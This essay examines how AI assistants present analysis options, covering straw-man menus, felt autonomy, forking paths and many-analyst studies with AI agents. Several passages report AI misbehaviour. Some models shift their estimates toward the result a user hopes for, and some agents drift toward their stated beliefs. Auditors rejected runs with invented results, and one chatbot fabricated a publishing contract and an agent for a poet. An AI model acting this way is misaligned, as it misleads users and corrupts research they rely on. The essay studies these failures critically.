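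People with only one available action made better decisions than everyone else and made them faster. This was almost guaranteed, since they could crash the drone only by letting the time run out. They also felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six actions, and this gap grew over the session. Two actions were enough to restore the feeling of autonomy, and adding more did not detectably increase it. The researchers warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", and they cite the work on adjustable algorithms as an example of how little control people may need.

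The researchers chose the extra actions in the two-action menu because people had picked them most often in an earlier study, so the wrong answers were tempting. The experiment shows that plausible alternatives can restore a feeling of autonomy but lower accuracy when the AI is always right. An alternative that nobody would choose might restore less of that feeling, but it would also lower accuracy less.

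Among people who had at least two actions to choose from, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions, with about five percentage points more correct answers for each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale. We would expect the opposite if feeling in charge made people careless. But this is weak evidence against premise four, because people learned after every decision whether the drone had survived, and success may have made them feel more autonomous.

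Faas and colleagues could not measure overreliance because the AI's set of actions always included the right one. In the tenth scenario every action led to a crash, so there was no mistake to catch. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the right action, people with only one option would have crashed each time it did so. Removing choice helps only when the AI is right more often than people choosing for themselves.

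Letting people choose whether to see an AI's advice can also reduce how much they use it. Faas and colleagues describe an experiment by De Vreede and others in which some people always had AI support and others could decide whether to reveal it for each decision. Those who always had it felt less autonomous but performed better. Faas and colleagues suspect that the others did worse because they used the mostly accurate support less. But people who are given no choice may still not accept the AI's decisions. Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers whose main job had become entering data for an AI and passing on its decisions. They began manipulating the data to regain some influence over the outcome.

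### A menu that uses what the person knows

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, used an AI to build menus meant to improve people's decisions. They tested the system on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each turn the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and fire may spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbours. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

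At each turn, the system builds the menu as follows.

1. An AI trained on the game scores every burning tile by how useful it would be to put that fire out.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It adds a small random amount, W, to the score of every tile except the best.
4. It keeps the best tile and every other tile whose score q satisfies q + W ≥ 1 − ε.
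5. The player has to pick one of the tiles that remain.

The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much choice the player has. Suppose five tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.89, 0.6 and 0, and ε is 0.1. A tile then needs a score of at least 0.9 to be offered, before W is taken into account. If W is 0.005, the player can choose between the first two tiles, and if W happens to be 0.02, the third is offered too. The player usually has no choice when ε is 0, and can pick any burning tile when ε is 1.

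The random amount makes the average result change smoothly as ε changes, so testing one value also gives information about nearby values. The researchers used this to design an efficient search for the best ε. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half. It then drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best one, halves the rest and repeats. The search compares values by how well people play, so a menu that made players feel in charge but lose more forest would do worse in the comparison.

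At the best setting, with ε about 0.1, players did 29.65 per cent better than people without help and 2.31 per cent better than the AI alone. The reward counts each tile that catches fire as a loss, so these percentages seem to mean that players lost about 30 per cent fewer tiles than people alone and 2 per cent fewer than the AI. If unaided players lost 40 tiles on average (a made-up figure), players with the menu would lose about 28.1 and the AI about 28.8. Most of the improvement over unaided players therefore came from excluding moves that the AI considered bad, and in this example the players' own choices saved less than one more tile.

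That small addition is still notable because the AI was far better at the game than the people were. The difference was statistically significant, and several settings of ε outperformed the AI. But the researchers tried many settings, and the best of many results tends to look better than it would in a fresh test. They also acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real decisions.

The menu helped because it kept close calls, where a person's judgement may improve on the AI's. Suppose that method A is right for 60 of 100 datasets and method B for the other 40, and that the assistant can't tell which is which, so it always recommends A. A biologist who knows her tissue can pick the right method for 75 of the datasets if the menu lists both A and B. If it lists A and a straw man that is never right, she still makes a choice, but she can't use what she knows, and the best she can do is accept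 A every time and get 60 right.

In general, letting users choose from a menu gives better results than always following its recommendation only if users gain more by rightly choosing another option than they lose by wrongly choosing one. Adding a straw man, an option clearly worse than the recommended one, can't improve results and will worsen them if a user mistakenly picks it.

One weakness of the wildfire menu is that it depends on the AI's scores. If the AI badly underrates the best move, a small ε will remove that move and the player can't choose it. Similarly, an assistant that underrates the reference atlas would leave it off the biologist's menu.

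### Advice from several AIs

Another way to give people options is to let several AIs answer the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran experiments with 348 people in Japan. In the main one, each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. Because the AIs were often wrong, this experiment could measure overreliance.

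Accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks, rising from about 71 to 74 per cent for incomes and from 64 to 68 per cent for dating. It was no higher with five AIs than with three. The number of AIs had no consistent effect on how readily people switched to the AIs' answer.

Afterwards, people rated from 0 to 6 how far they felt they had made the decision on their own initiative. For incomes, the average was 3.87 with one AI, 3.14 with three and 4.21 with five. The dip at three was statistically significant, but it was the only significant difference in thirty comparisons (ten questions on each of three tasks), and that many comparisons would produce one or two significant results by chance. For defendants and dating, the average ratings were between 4.20 and 4.78 and hardly depended on the number of AIs.

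If the dip is real, it fits premise four badly. People who saw three AIs on the income task had the weakest sense of having decided for themselves, yet they switched to the AIs' answer slightly more often than the others, though that difference could be due to chance. The most likely reason is that people who follow advice know they followed it. This is a problem for any study that asks about control after the decision, because the feeling of control can be a result of reliance as well as a cause of it.

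Disagreement among the AIs had a much clearer effect than the number of AIs. The table shows how often people gave up a correct answer when most of the three AIs were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% |

People overrelied about half as much when one of the three AIs dissented as when all three agreed. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since the researchers didn't assign agreement at random and a case that misleads all three AIs may also mislead people. Giving more weight to unanimous advice is also sensible. If the AIs erred independently, three that agreed would be right about 93 per cent of the time, while the majority in a two-to-one split would be right only 70 per cent. These AIs had learned from the same data, so their agreement was probably less reliable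 than that.

A dissenting AI argues for an answer that might be right, whereas an assistant that lists an alternative only to dismiss it makes a case for just one option. The effect of dissent suggests that serious alternatives could reduce overreliance. But each question in the study had only two answers, so the dissenter was right whenever the majority was wrong. In practice, the alternatives to a bad analysis method may also be bad.

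### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared how people respond to the same recommendation when it appears alone, with weak alternatives and with strong ones. Tsuchiya and Baba came closest, since they varied the number of options, used AIs that were often wrong and asked about initiative. But they didn't vary the quality of the alternatives, and although they measured whether people changed their answers, they didn't give them a way to investigate the advice.

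An experiment that did so could use small sets of cells whose types specialists have already established. Each participant would label 20 of them with an assistant's help. The assistant would recommend a sound method for 14 and an unsound one for 6, always in the same words and with the same label. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

- The first group sees the recommendation alone.
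- The second picks from a menu of the recommendation and two weak alternatives.
- The third picks from a menu of the recommendation and two strong alternatives.
- The fourth sees the same menu as the second, but the assistant announces that it will use the recommended method.

Everyone could refuse or ask for other methods. The fourth group has the same information as the second but makes no choice, so comparing the two groups would separate the effect of choosing from the effect of a flattering comparison.

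If a menu of strong alternatives includes the right method whenever the recommendation is wrong, people can find it without checking anything, and the menu will seem to help only because it contains the answer. The researchers should therefore include the right method in only half of those cases. The other half would show whether people who compare serious options notice that all of them are wrong.

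Participants could look up genes or test a second method before accepting, and the researchers would record these checks. Each check should take time, and correct labels should earn money, so that participants have reasons both to check and to skip checking. The researchers should report overreliance separately from acceptance of sound recommendations.

Felt control is better measured with separate questions about whether participants felt the decision was their own and how thorough the comparison felt. Asking about the odds of success would be less useful, given the null results of the lottery experiments. Asking questions can also make people more careful. Hsu and colleagues didn't ask about expectations in their feed experiment because the question might have changed them. To test for such an effect here, the researchers could question a random half of the participants and compare how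 much each half checked.

The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose that people accept 60 per cent of unsound recommendations when they see them alone and 70 per cent when weak alternatives accompany them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about this many independent decisions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

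Each participant makes six such decisions, but a careless person is likely to be careless in all six. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, six of them provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones, so each group needs about 150 people. To detect a rise of only 5 points, each group would need about 600 people.

The next table shows what the main explanations predict, with invented percentages of unsound recommendations accepted.

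| Explanation | Recommendation alone | Weak alternatives, user picks | Weak alternatives, assistant picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing makes people check less | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Weak alternatives flatter the recommendation | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Weak alternatives cause distrust | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| The menu makes no difference | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first row would support premise four if people who picked from the menu also made fewer checks and felt more strongly that they had compared the options thoroughly. The second row would mean that straw men do harm for a reason unrelated to feeling in control. If people who picked from the menu reported a stronger sense of authorship but checked as much as everyone else, premise four would be wrong, at least for this task. These effects could also occur together, and distrust could cancel out a drop in checking, so the researchers should examine the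 number of checks as well as the final decisions.

The group with strong alternatives would show whether offering better options solves the problem. If its members also check less than people who see only the recommendation, and miss more errors when the right method isn't listed, then choosing is itself a risk, even when every option is reasonable.

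## When AI proposes the analysis in scientific research

An experiment on menus can use cells whose types specialists already know, but the biologist has no known answers to check her own dataset against. This is part of what makes research a hard case. A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out within minutes, because the program crashes or fails a test. A biologist who accepts a bad marker list still gets a tidy chart of cell types, and she may learn of the mistake only years later, when another laboratory can't reproduce her result, or never.

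The biologist's conclusions are also harder to test than software. She wants a justified belief about her cells, and code can run without errors and still not give her one. Suppose she compares three sick mice with three healthy ones, and the AI assistant treats the thousands of cells from these six animals as independent observations. The analysis could then produce dozens of tiny p-values (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect), even though six mice may be too few to show anything. A test suite would catch this only if somebody had already thought of the problem.

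The bioinformatics practitioner who complained about straw men also says that AI can make results harder to interpret. Before AI, a researcher had to find, understand and code a method herself, and in doing so she learned what it assumed and what results to expect. With an agent, she can run an analysis she had never heard of a minute earlier. After several such rounds, the practitioner says, she can no longer tell whether a result should please, disappoint or confuse her, although each new analysis still feels like progress.

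This is one practitioner's account, and the practitioner accepts that people misused statistics long before AI. But it offers a reason for poor checking unrelated to feeling in control. The biologist may be willing to check a result but not know what a wrong one would look like.

### Forking paths

Many research questions have no single right analysis. Two competent biologists could disagree about which cells are too damaged to include, or how to correct for differences between laboratory batches. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. Each decision is a fork, and the sequence of choices from dataset to result is an analysis pathway. Gelman and Loken warned that a researcher who runs only one test can still mislead herself if she chose it after seeing the data, because different data might have led her to a different test.

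Many-analyst studies measure how much these choices matter by giving several teams the same data and question. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, or slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, or nearly triple the odds.

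In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and others, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that the factors Breznau's group could identify explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation in results.

Findings like these complicate the idea of overreliance, because advice can mislead without being wrong. An assistant can recommend a defensible method that gives a positive result when an equally defensible one would have given a negative result. The biologist can reasonably accept the method, but she would be wrong to believe the result as firmly as if every reasonable method had produced it.

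### Counting the pathways

If an analysis takes six decisions, and an assistant offers three options for each and recommends one, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible pathways. A user who accepts every recommendation follows one of them. Even a user who rejects one recommendation in ten, at random, has a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of following that same pathway.

Now suppose that each menu omits one defensible option, as the biologist's menu omitted the reference atlas. Six decisions with four options each give 4⁶, or 4,096, pathways. Each menu shows three of the four options, so together the menus cover 3⁶, or 729, pathways, about 18 per cent of the total.

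This calculation gives a best case for the menus' coverage, because it assumes that every listed option is defensible. If one of the three is a straw man, each decision has two defensible options on the menu and one missing. The menus then cover 64 of 729 defensible pathways, or about 9 per cent. If both alternatives are straw men, the menus contain only one of 64 defensible pathways, and the user has no real choice at any point.

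However, the percentages are a poor guide to how much the user misses, because some analytic choices affect the result far more than others. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund. One hypothesis was about trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had shrunk by 4.6 per cent. This one choice explained 95 per cent of the variation between agents. A menu that left out either measure would hide nearly all of this disagreement, however many options it offered for other choices.

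An assistant also makes many choices without asking. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in an analysis's code but not in its write-up. An assistant that asks the user six questions may make dozens of other choices in its code, and the user might reasonably assume that the six were the ones that mattered.

### AI analysts that disagree

Bertran and colleagues ran a many-analyst study with AI in place of the human teams. Each AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose and ran its models, and wrote a report, with no human involved. The study used three datasets. The first was the football referee dataset. The second came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The third came from American election surveys and was used to test whether people who watch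 more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

The researchers ran AI analysts on four language models and gave each analyst one of five personas. One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The other two had instructions to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

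The analyses that passed still disagreed widely. In the election data, they disagreed about the direction of the effect, depending on choices such as which other variables to adjust for and whether to pool several election years. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one. Different models with the same persona also reached different conclusions, especially about the referees and the programmers.

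The 66-point gap is a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The most extreme persona was told to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by whatever means, an instruction few honest researchers would give. Analysts prompted only to expect the hypothesis to be true or false differed modestly. The auditor also rejected more than half of the runs by confirmation-seeking personas, compared with less than a quarter of the rest. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, the auditor was one of the four models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it rejected that model's runs least often. This may be because those runs were the best, or because the auditor applied the same standards that Sonnet had used in its analyses.

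Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to shift an AI agent's results. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' results was 72 per cent as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes.

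The agents in this experiment could try many more models. Each worked through ten rounds, fitting ten models per round with all its earlier results in view, and then picked one of the 100 to report. The pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged after that. At one point, two agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent added controls in case differences between countries were distorting the estimate.

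Both responses would look reasonable in a published paper. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports. Miao and colleagues also showed 40 of the reports to people with doctoral-level statistical training, and most reviewers passed 31 of those. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, so a pass is weak evidence that a report is good, though it better supports the conclusion that a reader can't tell from a finished report how the analyst arrived at it.

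The drift over ten rounds is probably the most important finding about menus. A biologist who sees a result after each decision, and whose assistant knows what she believes, is in a similar position. Each recommendation could be defensible while the sequence is biased in one direction, so she could inspect every menu carefully and still miss the bias.

### A narrow set of pathways

AI analysts can also agree too much. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared them with 164 human research teams that had tested six finance hypotheses on the same 720 million trades. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the teams' instructions and a description of the dataset, and ran the code it wrote. They recorded which option each analyst had chosen at every fork in the analysis. The hypothesis about market efficiency alone has seven forks, which produce 1,440 possible pathways. The table shows some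 of the choices on that hypothesis.

| Choice | Human teams | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend over time | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes between periods | 58% | 0% |
| Trim or cap extreme values | 34% | 0% |
| Analyse the data day by day | 32% | 1% |

The AIs' estimates varied much less than the teams', and on the more complex hypotheses they also centred on different values. When the researchers recalculated the results from a common set of pathways, the median estimate of the annual change in market efficiency was +3.5 per cent for the AIs and −4.8 per cent for the teams.

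The AIs weren't necessarily wrong, and Huang and colleagues call some of their deviations benevolent. For example, averaging daily relative changes and scaling them up to a year biases the estimate downwards, and the AIs avoided that combination. Their neglect of extreme values is harder to defend, but they never saw the trades, so they had little reason to think any needed removing. An assistant that can open the data might behave differently.

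Wide disagreement among AIs is compatible with a narrow set of pathways, because the two studies made different comparisons. Bertran and colleagues compared AIs with each other and deliberately varied the model and the persona. Huang and colleagues compared AIs with people and gave one main model the same neutral instructions each time. AIs can disagree a good deal among themselves while all of them leave out methods that many people use.

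Gao and Xiao found both patterns in a single experiment. Their 150 Claude agents reached conflicting results, but all of them fitted a trend. None averaged relative changes, as 58 per cent of the human teams had done. This may be partly because the instructions called for an average change per year. Much of the disagreement came from differences between models. To measure market efficiency, all the Claude Opus 4.6 agents chose one family of measures, and 87 per cent of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents chose another. To measure trading volume, 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex.

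The biologist usually works with one assistant, so her menus probably reflect one model's tendencies, and she doesn't see how models differ. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running a task many times because AI agents can reach different conclusions from the same data. Repeated runs would reveal some of the variation, but 150 runs didn't turn up the method that most human teams had used.

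Asking other AIs for a second opinion may not help much either. When Gao and Xiao gave their agents written reviews by other AIs, 42 per cent of the agents changed a measure, but the results stayed as spread out as before. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and where they converged, they seemed to be copying. Most agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and most that had counted shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either move.

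### When the user hopes for a particular result

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested the practitioner's other complaint, about sycophancy, on data with a known answer. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. Prices at the merged hospitals rose by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and not at all in three others, averaging about 4.2 per cent by the end. A sound but simple analysis would find a rise of about 2 per cent, because it includes months before the merger had its full effect.

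Fourteen models analysed the data in response to three requests. In the first, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, in the second to show that they do, and in the third to show that they do not. Allen and Peterson measured how far the third request lowered a model's estimate as (N − P) / N, where N is the model's average estimate after the neutral request and P is its average after the third. A model whose estimate fell from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent would score 0.75, and one whose estimate didn't change would score 0.

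The models that were most accurate after the neutral request were often the ones whose results shifted most toward what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that there were none. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several defensible analyses and infer which result the user wants has more ways to produce that result. Developers have since replaced these models, and their successors may not show the same pattern.

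A model that reported a 20 per cent rise whatever the user wanted would score a perfect 0 for susceptibility but be useless. The requests were also blunt, and some models may have understood "Use the attached dataset to show this effect" as a request to argue one side. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present its findings sympathetically without changing its estimate, which seems right. But the shift in the estimate may be smaller when a researcher mentions her hypothesis only in passing, as Bertran and colleagues found with analysts that only expected a result.

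These experiments involved no menus and no human users, so they show only what happens before a person sees any options. Sycophancy affects how often the recommendation is wrong, and straw men might affect how often people accept it. Suppose that 10 in 100 recommendations are wrong after a neutral request and 20 in 100 when the user has said what she hopes to find. Suppose also that people accept 60 per cent of wrong recommendations that appear alone and 70 per cent of those that appear beside straw men. The next table shows how many wrong recommendations people would accept per 100 decisions.

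| | Recommendation alone | With straw men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 6 | 7 |
| User states the result she hopes for | 12 | 14 |

With these invented figures, sycophancy doubles the number of mistakes and the straw men increase it by a sixth. Someone who studied only real sessions, in which hopeful users choose from menus, would see 14 mistakes and might blame the menus for all of them, though better menus would only reduce the number to 12. The two problems could also reinforce each other if an assistant gave its weakest descriptions to the methods most likely to disappoint the user.

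### Illusions of understanding

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett gave a broader account of how AI could mislead scientists, describing three illusions. Under an illusion of explanatory depth, researchers who rely on AI think they understand something more deeply than they do. Under an illusion of exploratory breadth, as Crockett (2026) restates it in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, they mistake the questions that automated tools can address for all the questions they could ask. Under an illusion of objectivity, they treat AI as a neutral source, although it reflects the viewpoints of its engineers and the people represented in its training data.

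If we extend the illusion of exploratory breadth from questions to methods, it is the illusion that a menu could most directly produce. The biologist would be under this illusion if she assumed that her menu was complete. A single recommendation is less likely to have this effect, because it doesn't look like a survey of the available methods.

The other two illusions have less to do with menus. A fluent explanation could make the biologist overestimate how well she understands a method, whether or not the assistant lists any others. She might take the label "recommended" for a neutral verdict, but she might take a single confident answer the same way. A menu could even weaken the illusion of objectivity by showing that somebody has to choose.

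Crockett also warns of scientific monocultures, in which a narrow set of methods and questions dominates a field. The finance experiments make this worry more concrete. If thousands of researchers accept recommendations from a few models that never average relative changes or trim extreme values, the researchers' results could agree because they used the same method. Others might then mistake the agreement for replication.

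### Better methods and cheaper checks

Researchers often choose their analyses uncritically even without AI. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a 2024 post on Gelman's blog, a contributor called Jessica reports a fear of "lowest common denominator" analyses, in which people paste in their data and the model runs whatever is most popular. But she points out that many people already treat statistics as a ritual, struggle to keep several possibilities in mind, and rarely question the assumptions behind standard choices. She suggests that an assistant could track assumptions and alternatives and interrupt the analyst at the right moments.

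An assistant may also know better methods than its user. If the biologist had planned to label every cell by its most active gene, the marker list would have been a big improvement, and a menu that included the atlas would have been an even bigger one. She would still have little intuition for a method she had just learned about, but that may do less harm than confidently using a worse method.

AI also makes it cheap to run many analysis pathways and see whether their results agree, which is called multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices in a published study, another judges whether each is valid, and others run the valid combinations and check the code. They applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of computing per paper. Many-analyst studies with human teams are far more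 expensive. The 164 finance teams together did about as much work as one person would do in 27 years.

In some papers, most valid specifications supported the main conclusion, but in two papers none did. Five of the ten papers included robustness claims that their own data didn't support. A human researcher who picks a single analysis pathway can evidently miss a great deal even when no AI proposes the options.

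The same exercise gives a rough idea of how good AI-written options are. Of the 1,857 options the listing agent proposed, the judging agent rated 51 per cent valid, 34 per cent questionable and 15 per cent invalid. A menu of three drawn at random from such a list would contain one or two valid options on average. An assistant writing a menu might do better, because it can pick its best few ideas, whereas the listing agent was meant to be thorough. The judge was also an AI, and a strict one, since it rejected the published main choice in three of the ten papers.

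Cheap analysis also makes it easier for researchers to cheat or fool themselves. Miao and colleagues put the cost of one agent's analysis at about $1.68, so a researcher could buy 100 for about $168 and publish the one she liked best. To detect this, they propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable pathway would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it by having AI agents sample many pathways. In the human study of immigration, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05. We would expect about 5 per cent if the teams had chosen pathways at random from the range the agents sampled.

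Some of that excess may come from selective reporting, but it could also come from the agents. If AIs leave out methods that people commonly use, as they did in finance, an ordinary human analysis can look extreme beside theirs. A multiverse built by AI has the same weakness as a menu written by AI, because both are limited to the methods the model generates.

### People choosing from AI proposals

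The experiments with AI analysts are useful evidence about what an assistant might recommend, but not about whether a person would accept it, because the analysts were autonomous. Bertran and colleagues argue that their results extend to ordinary users, since a researcher's description of her hypothesis as plausible acts much like a persona prompt. That is reasonable for the assistant's behaviour, but a researcher can also reject a suggestion or recognise that a result makes no sense.

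Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, studied a situation closer to the biologist's. They asked 13 data analysts to work on the football referee data in a computational notebook. An experimenter, with some help from language models, posed as an AI assistant and sent them suggestions, such as controlling for the players' ages or checking for missing data. The analysts could benefit from many kinds of suggestion, but how helpful they found one depended on its timing and on their own background in statistics and the subject. They also wanted to finish quickly, while the suggestions were meant to encourage careful planning.

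If that is typical, researchers may choose the recommended option from a menu because it is the quickest way to continue working. This would lead to the same unchecked choices as an illusion of control, even if the researchers had no such illusion. However, 13 people are too few to show how often analysts accept bad suggestions. They were also already working on their own analyses when they received the suggestions, whereas an assistant's menu may be the first plan a researcher sees.

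A study of menus in research could use the simulated hospitals, since the true price rise is known. Researchers could give people six menus in a row, with or without straw-man options, then ask for a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true effect. The width of those ranges would show whether people who had picked a pathway from menus remembered that other pathways existed.

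## Offering options honestly and helping people judge them

An assistant that offers options can't avoid steering. When it suggests methods to a biologist, it has to put one first, describe some at greater length than others and leave most out, and any of these can change which one the biologist picks. Even alphabetical order favours the methods near the top. Steering isn't a fault in itself, because all advice does it, including good advice from a colleague.

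*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, summarises three philosophical accounts of manipulation. Manipulative influence may bypass a person's reasoning, trick her into a faulty state of mind such as a false belief, or pressure her in a way that is hard to resist but falls short of force. The biologist is under little pressure, since she can refuse the marker list with a keypress, and she reasons well about the three options in front of her. Her case is closest to trickery, because she comes away falsely believing that she has seen the serious methods.

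This can happen without anyone intending it, such as when a model adds two poor options only because its format calls for more than one. The effect on the biologist is the same, so it makes more sense to judge a menu by the beliefs it gives a reasonable user than by the motives behind it. On this view, a menu misleads if it leaves a reasonable user with a false belief about her options that matters to her choice.

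### Three standards for a menu

One possible standard is that an adviser should be willing to disclose why each option is on the list. The biologist's menu fails this standard, because an adviser would not want to say, "I included the most active gene because I needed something to put beside my recommendation." But the standard is too easy to meet. An assistant could label the bad option "for comparison only", which would be honest but unhelpful. It could also explain all three options truthfully without mentioning the atlas, because the standard covers only what is on the list. And a language model's account of why it listed an option may be a plausible story it composed afterwards.

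A stricter standard is to offer only alternatives that a competent person could choose. This rules out straw men such as the most active gene, and probably labelling several thousand cells by hand. Bad options that the user raised herself should be an exception. If the biologist had asked about the most active gene, the assistant should discuss it and explain why it is a poor idea. It is also useful to mention a common mistake, as long as the assistant clearly presents it as a warning.

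The third standard is that the menu includes the strongest alternative to the recommended option. The table applies all three standards to four versions of the menu.

| Menu | Adviser would disclose the reasons | Competent person could choose each alternative | Strongest rival included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker genes, most active gene, thousands of cells by hand | No | No | No |
| Marker genes, or marker genes plus hand-labelling of unclear cells | Yes | Yes | No |
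| Marker genes alone | Yes | No alternatives | No |
| Marker genes, reference atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second menu still omits the atlas, though it would satisfy most critics of straw men. Suppose, with invented figures, that the atlas labels 90 per cent of the biologist's cells correctly, marker genes 75 per cent and the most active gene 20 per cent. A careful user would get 75 per cent right with or without the straw man, but 90 per cent if the atlas were added. Including the strongest rival therefore matters most, although it is also the hardest standard to apply.

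An assistant can't list a method it doesn't know, and specialists may disagree about which alternative is strongest. Omitting a method out of ignorance isn't dishonest, but the assistant can still mislead people if it presents two methods as though they were the whole field. It can avoid this by saying how far it looked. "I compared the two methods I know and haven't searched the literature" is true whether or not a better method exists, and it gives a novice a reason to ask about other methods.

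### One recommendation or several options

Some people would rather get one recommendation than a list of options. A plain "I would use marker genes" is quicker to read and doesn't imply that the AI compared alternatives. If the research on single-option aversion applies here, it may also make users more inclined to look for other options than a padded list would.

One objection to offering a novice only one method is that she has less to compare and may not know what to ask. Experiments on cognitive surrender also found that people accept single answers from chatbots very readily. But adding a straw man hardly helps, because comparing a sound method with an absurd one tells her almost nothing about the sound one.

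A plain recommendation is therefore better than a menu padded with weak options, but worse than a menu that includes a good alternative when one exists. An assistant can also mention the alternative in its recommendation: "I would use marker genes, because I can't find an atlas for this tissue. If you have one, use that." The biologist still has only one recommendation to approve, but she now knows about the atlas method and when to prefer it. If the assistant knows of only one defensible method, it should say so without adding others.

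### The illusion of opting

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a related but much larger worry. The paper builds on philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 account of big decisions, which transform a person, are often irreversible and leave her aware of the life she didn't choose. Opting means confronting such a decision and taking it up as one's own. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting, in which coercion moves someone into a new outlook, and drifting, in which she slides into a new life through inertia or a series of small steps. The illusion of opting arises when AI leads people to convert or drift while they seem to be making a meaningful choice. Having many options doesn't prevent this, because opting involves more than selecting one.

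The most striking example in the paper is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poetry. Over several months a chatbot praised his poems, and in the end it promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office for an explanation. The chatbot invented the contract, and we can object to that without a theory of opting. Ji's other example is a better test of the theory because nobody has lied to the person choosing. A student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while the same technology is reducing the simple coding work that graduates used to start with.

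Much of this doesn't apply to labelling cells. The biologist can relabel them later, she already knows she wants correct labels, and choosing a method won't change what she values. She therefore has little need for what Ji calls existential honesty, the demand that AI systems not present the worth of an unknown future as if a prediction had settled it.

The researcher can also drift into relying on a gene list that a model wrote from memory. She uses it to label the cells, compares sick mice with healthy ones, drafts a paper and applies for a grant to follow up the result. Each step is routine, but going back gets harder. Relabelling might take an afternoon in the first week and a month once the paper is drafted, and after publication it might damage her reputation. No one ever asks her whether she wants to stake three years on that list.

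Two of the proposed remedies also work on this scale. The first is to keep a lasting record of the alternatives and the assumptions behind a recommendation, so that people can return to them. A coding agent could add a line to the project's log, such as "Labelled with marker genes from memory; no atlas used." The second is to consider who is asking. A biologist with a statistician nearby can treat the assistant as one adviser among several, but a biologist working alone may have no other adviser.

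The theory is harder to use as a measure, because someone who drifts into a decision can look just like someone who opts for it, and Ji's argument doesn't include a test to tell them apart. Researchers could at least ask people a week after the decision what else they might have done.

### Developers' rules and a list of dark patterns

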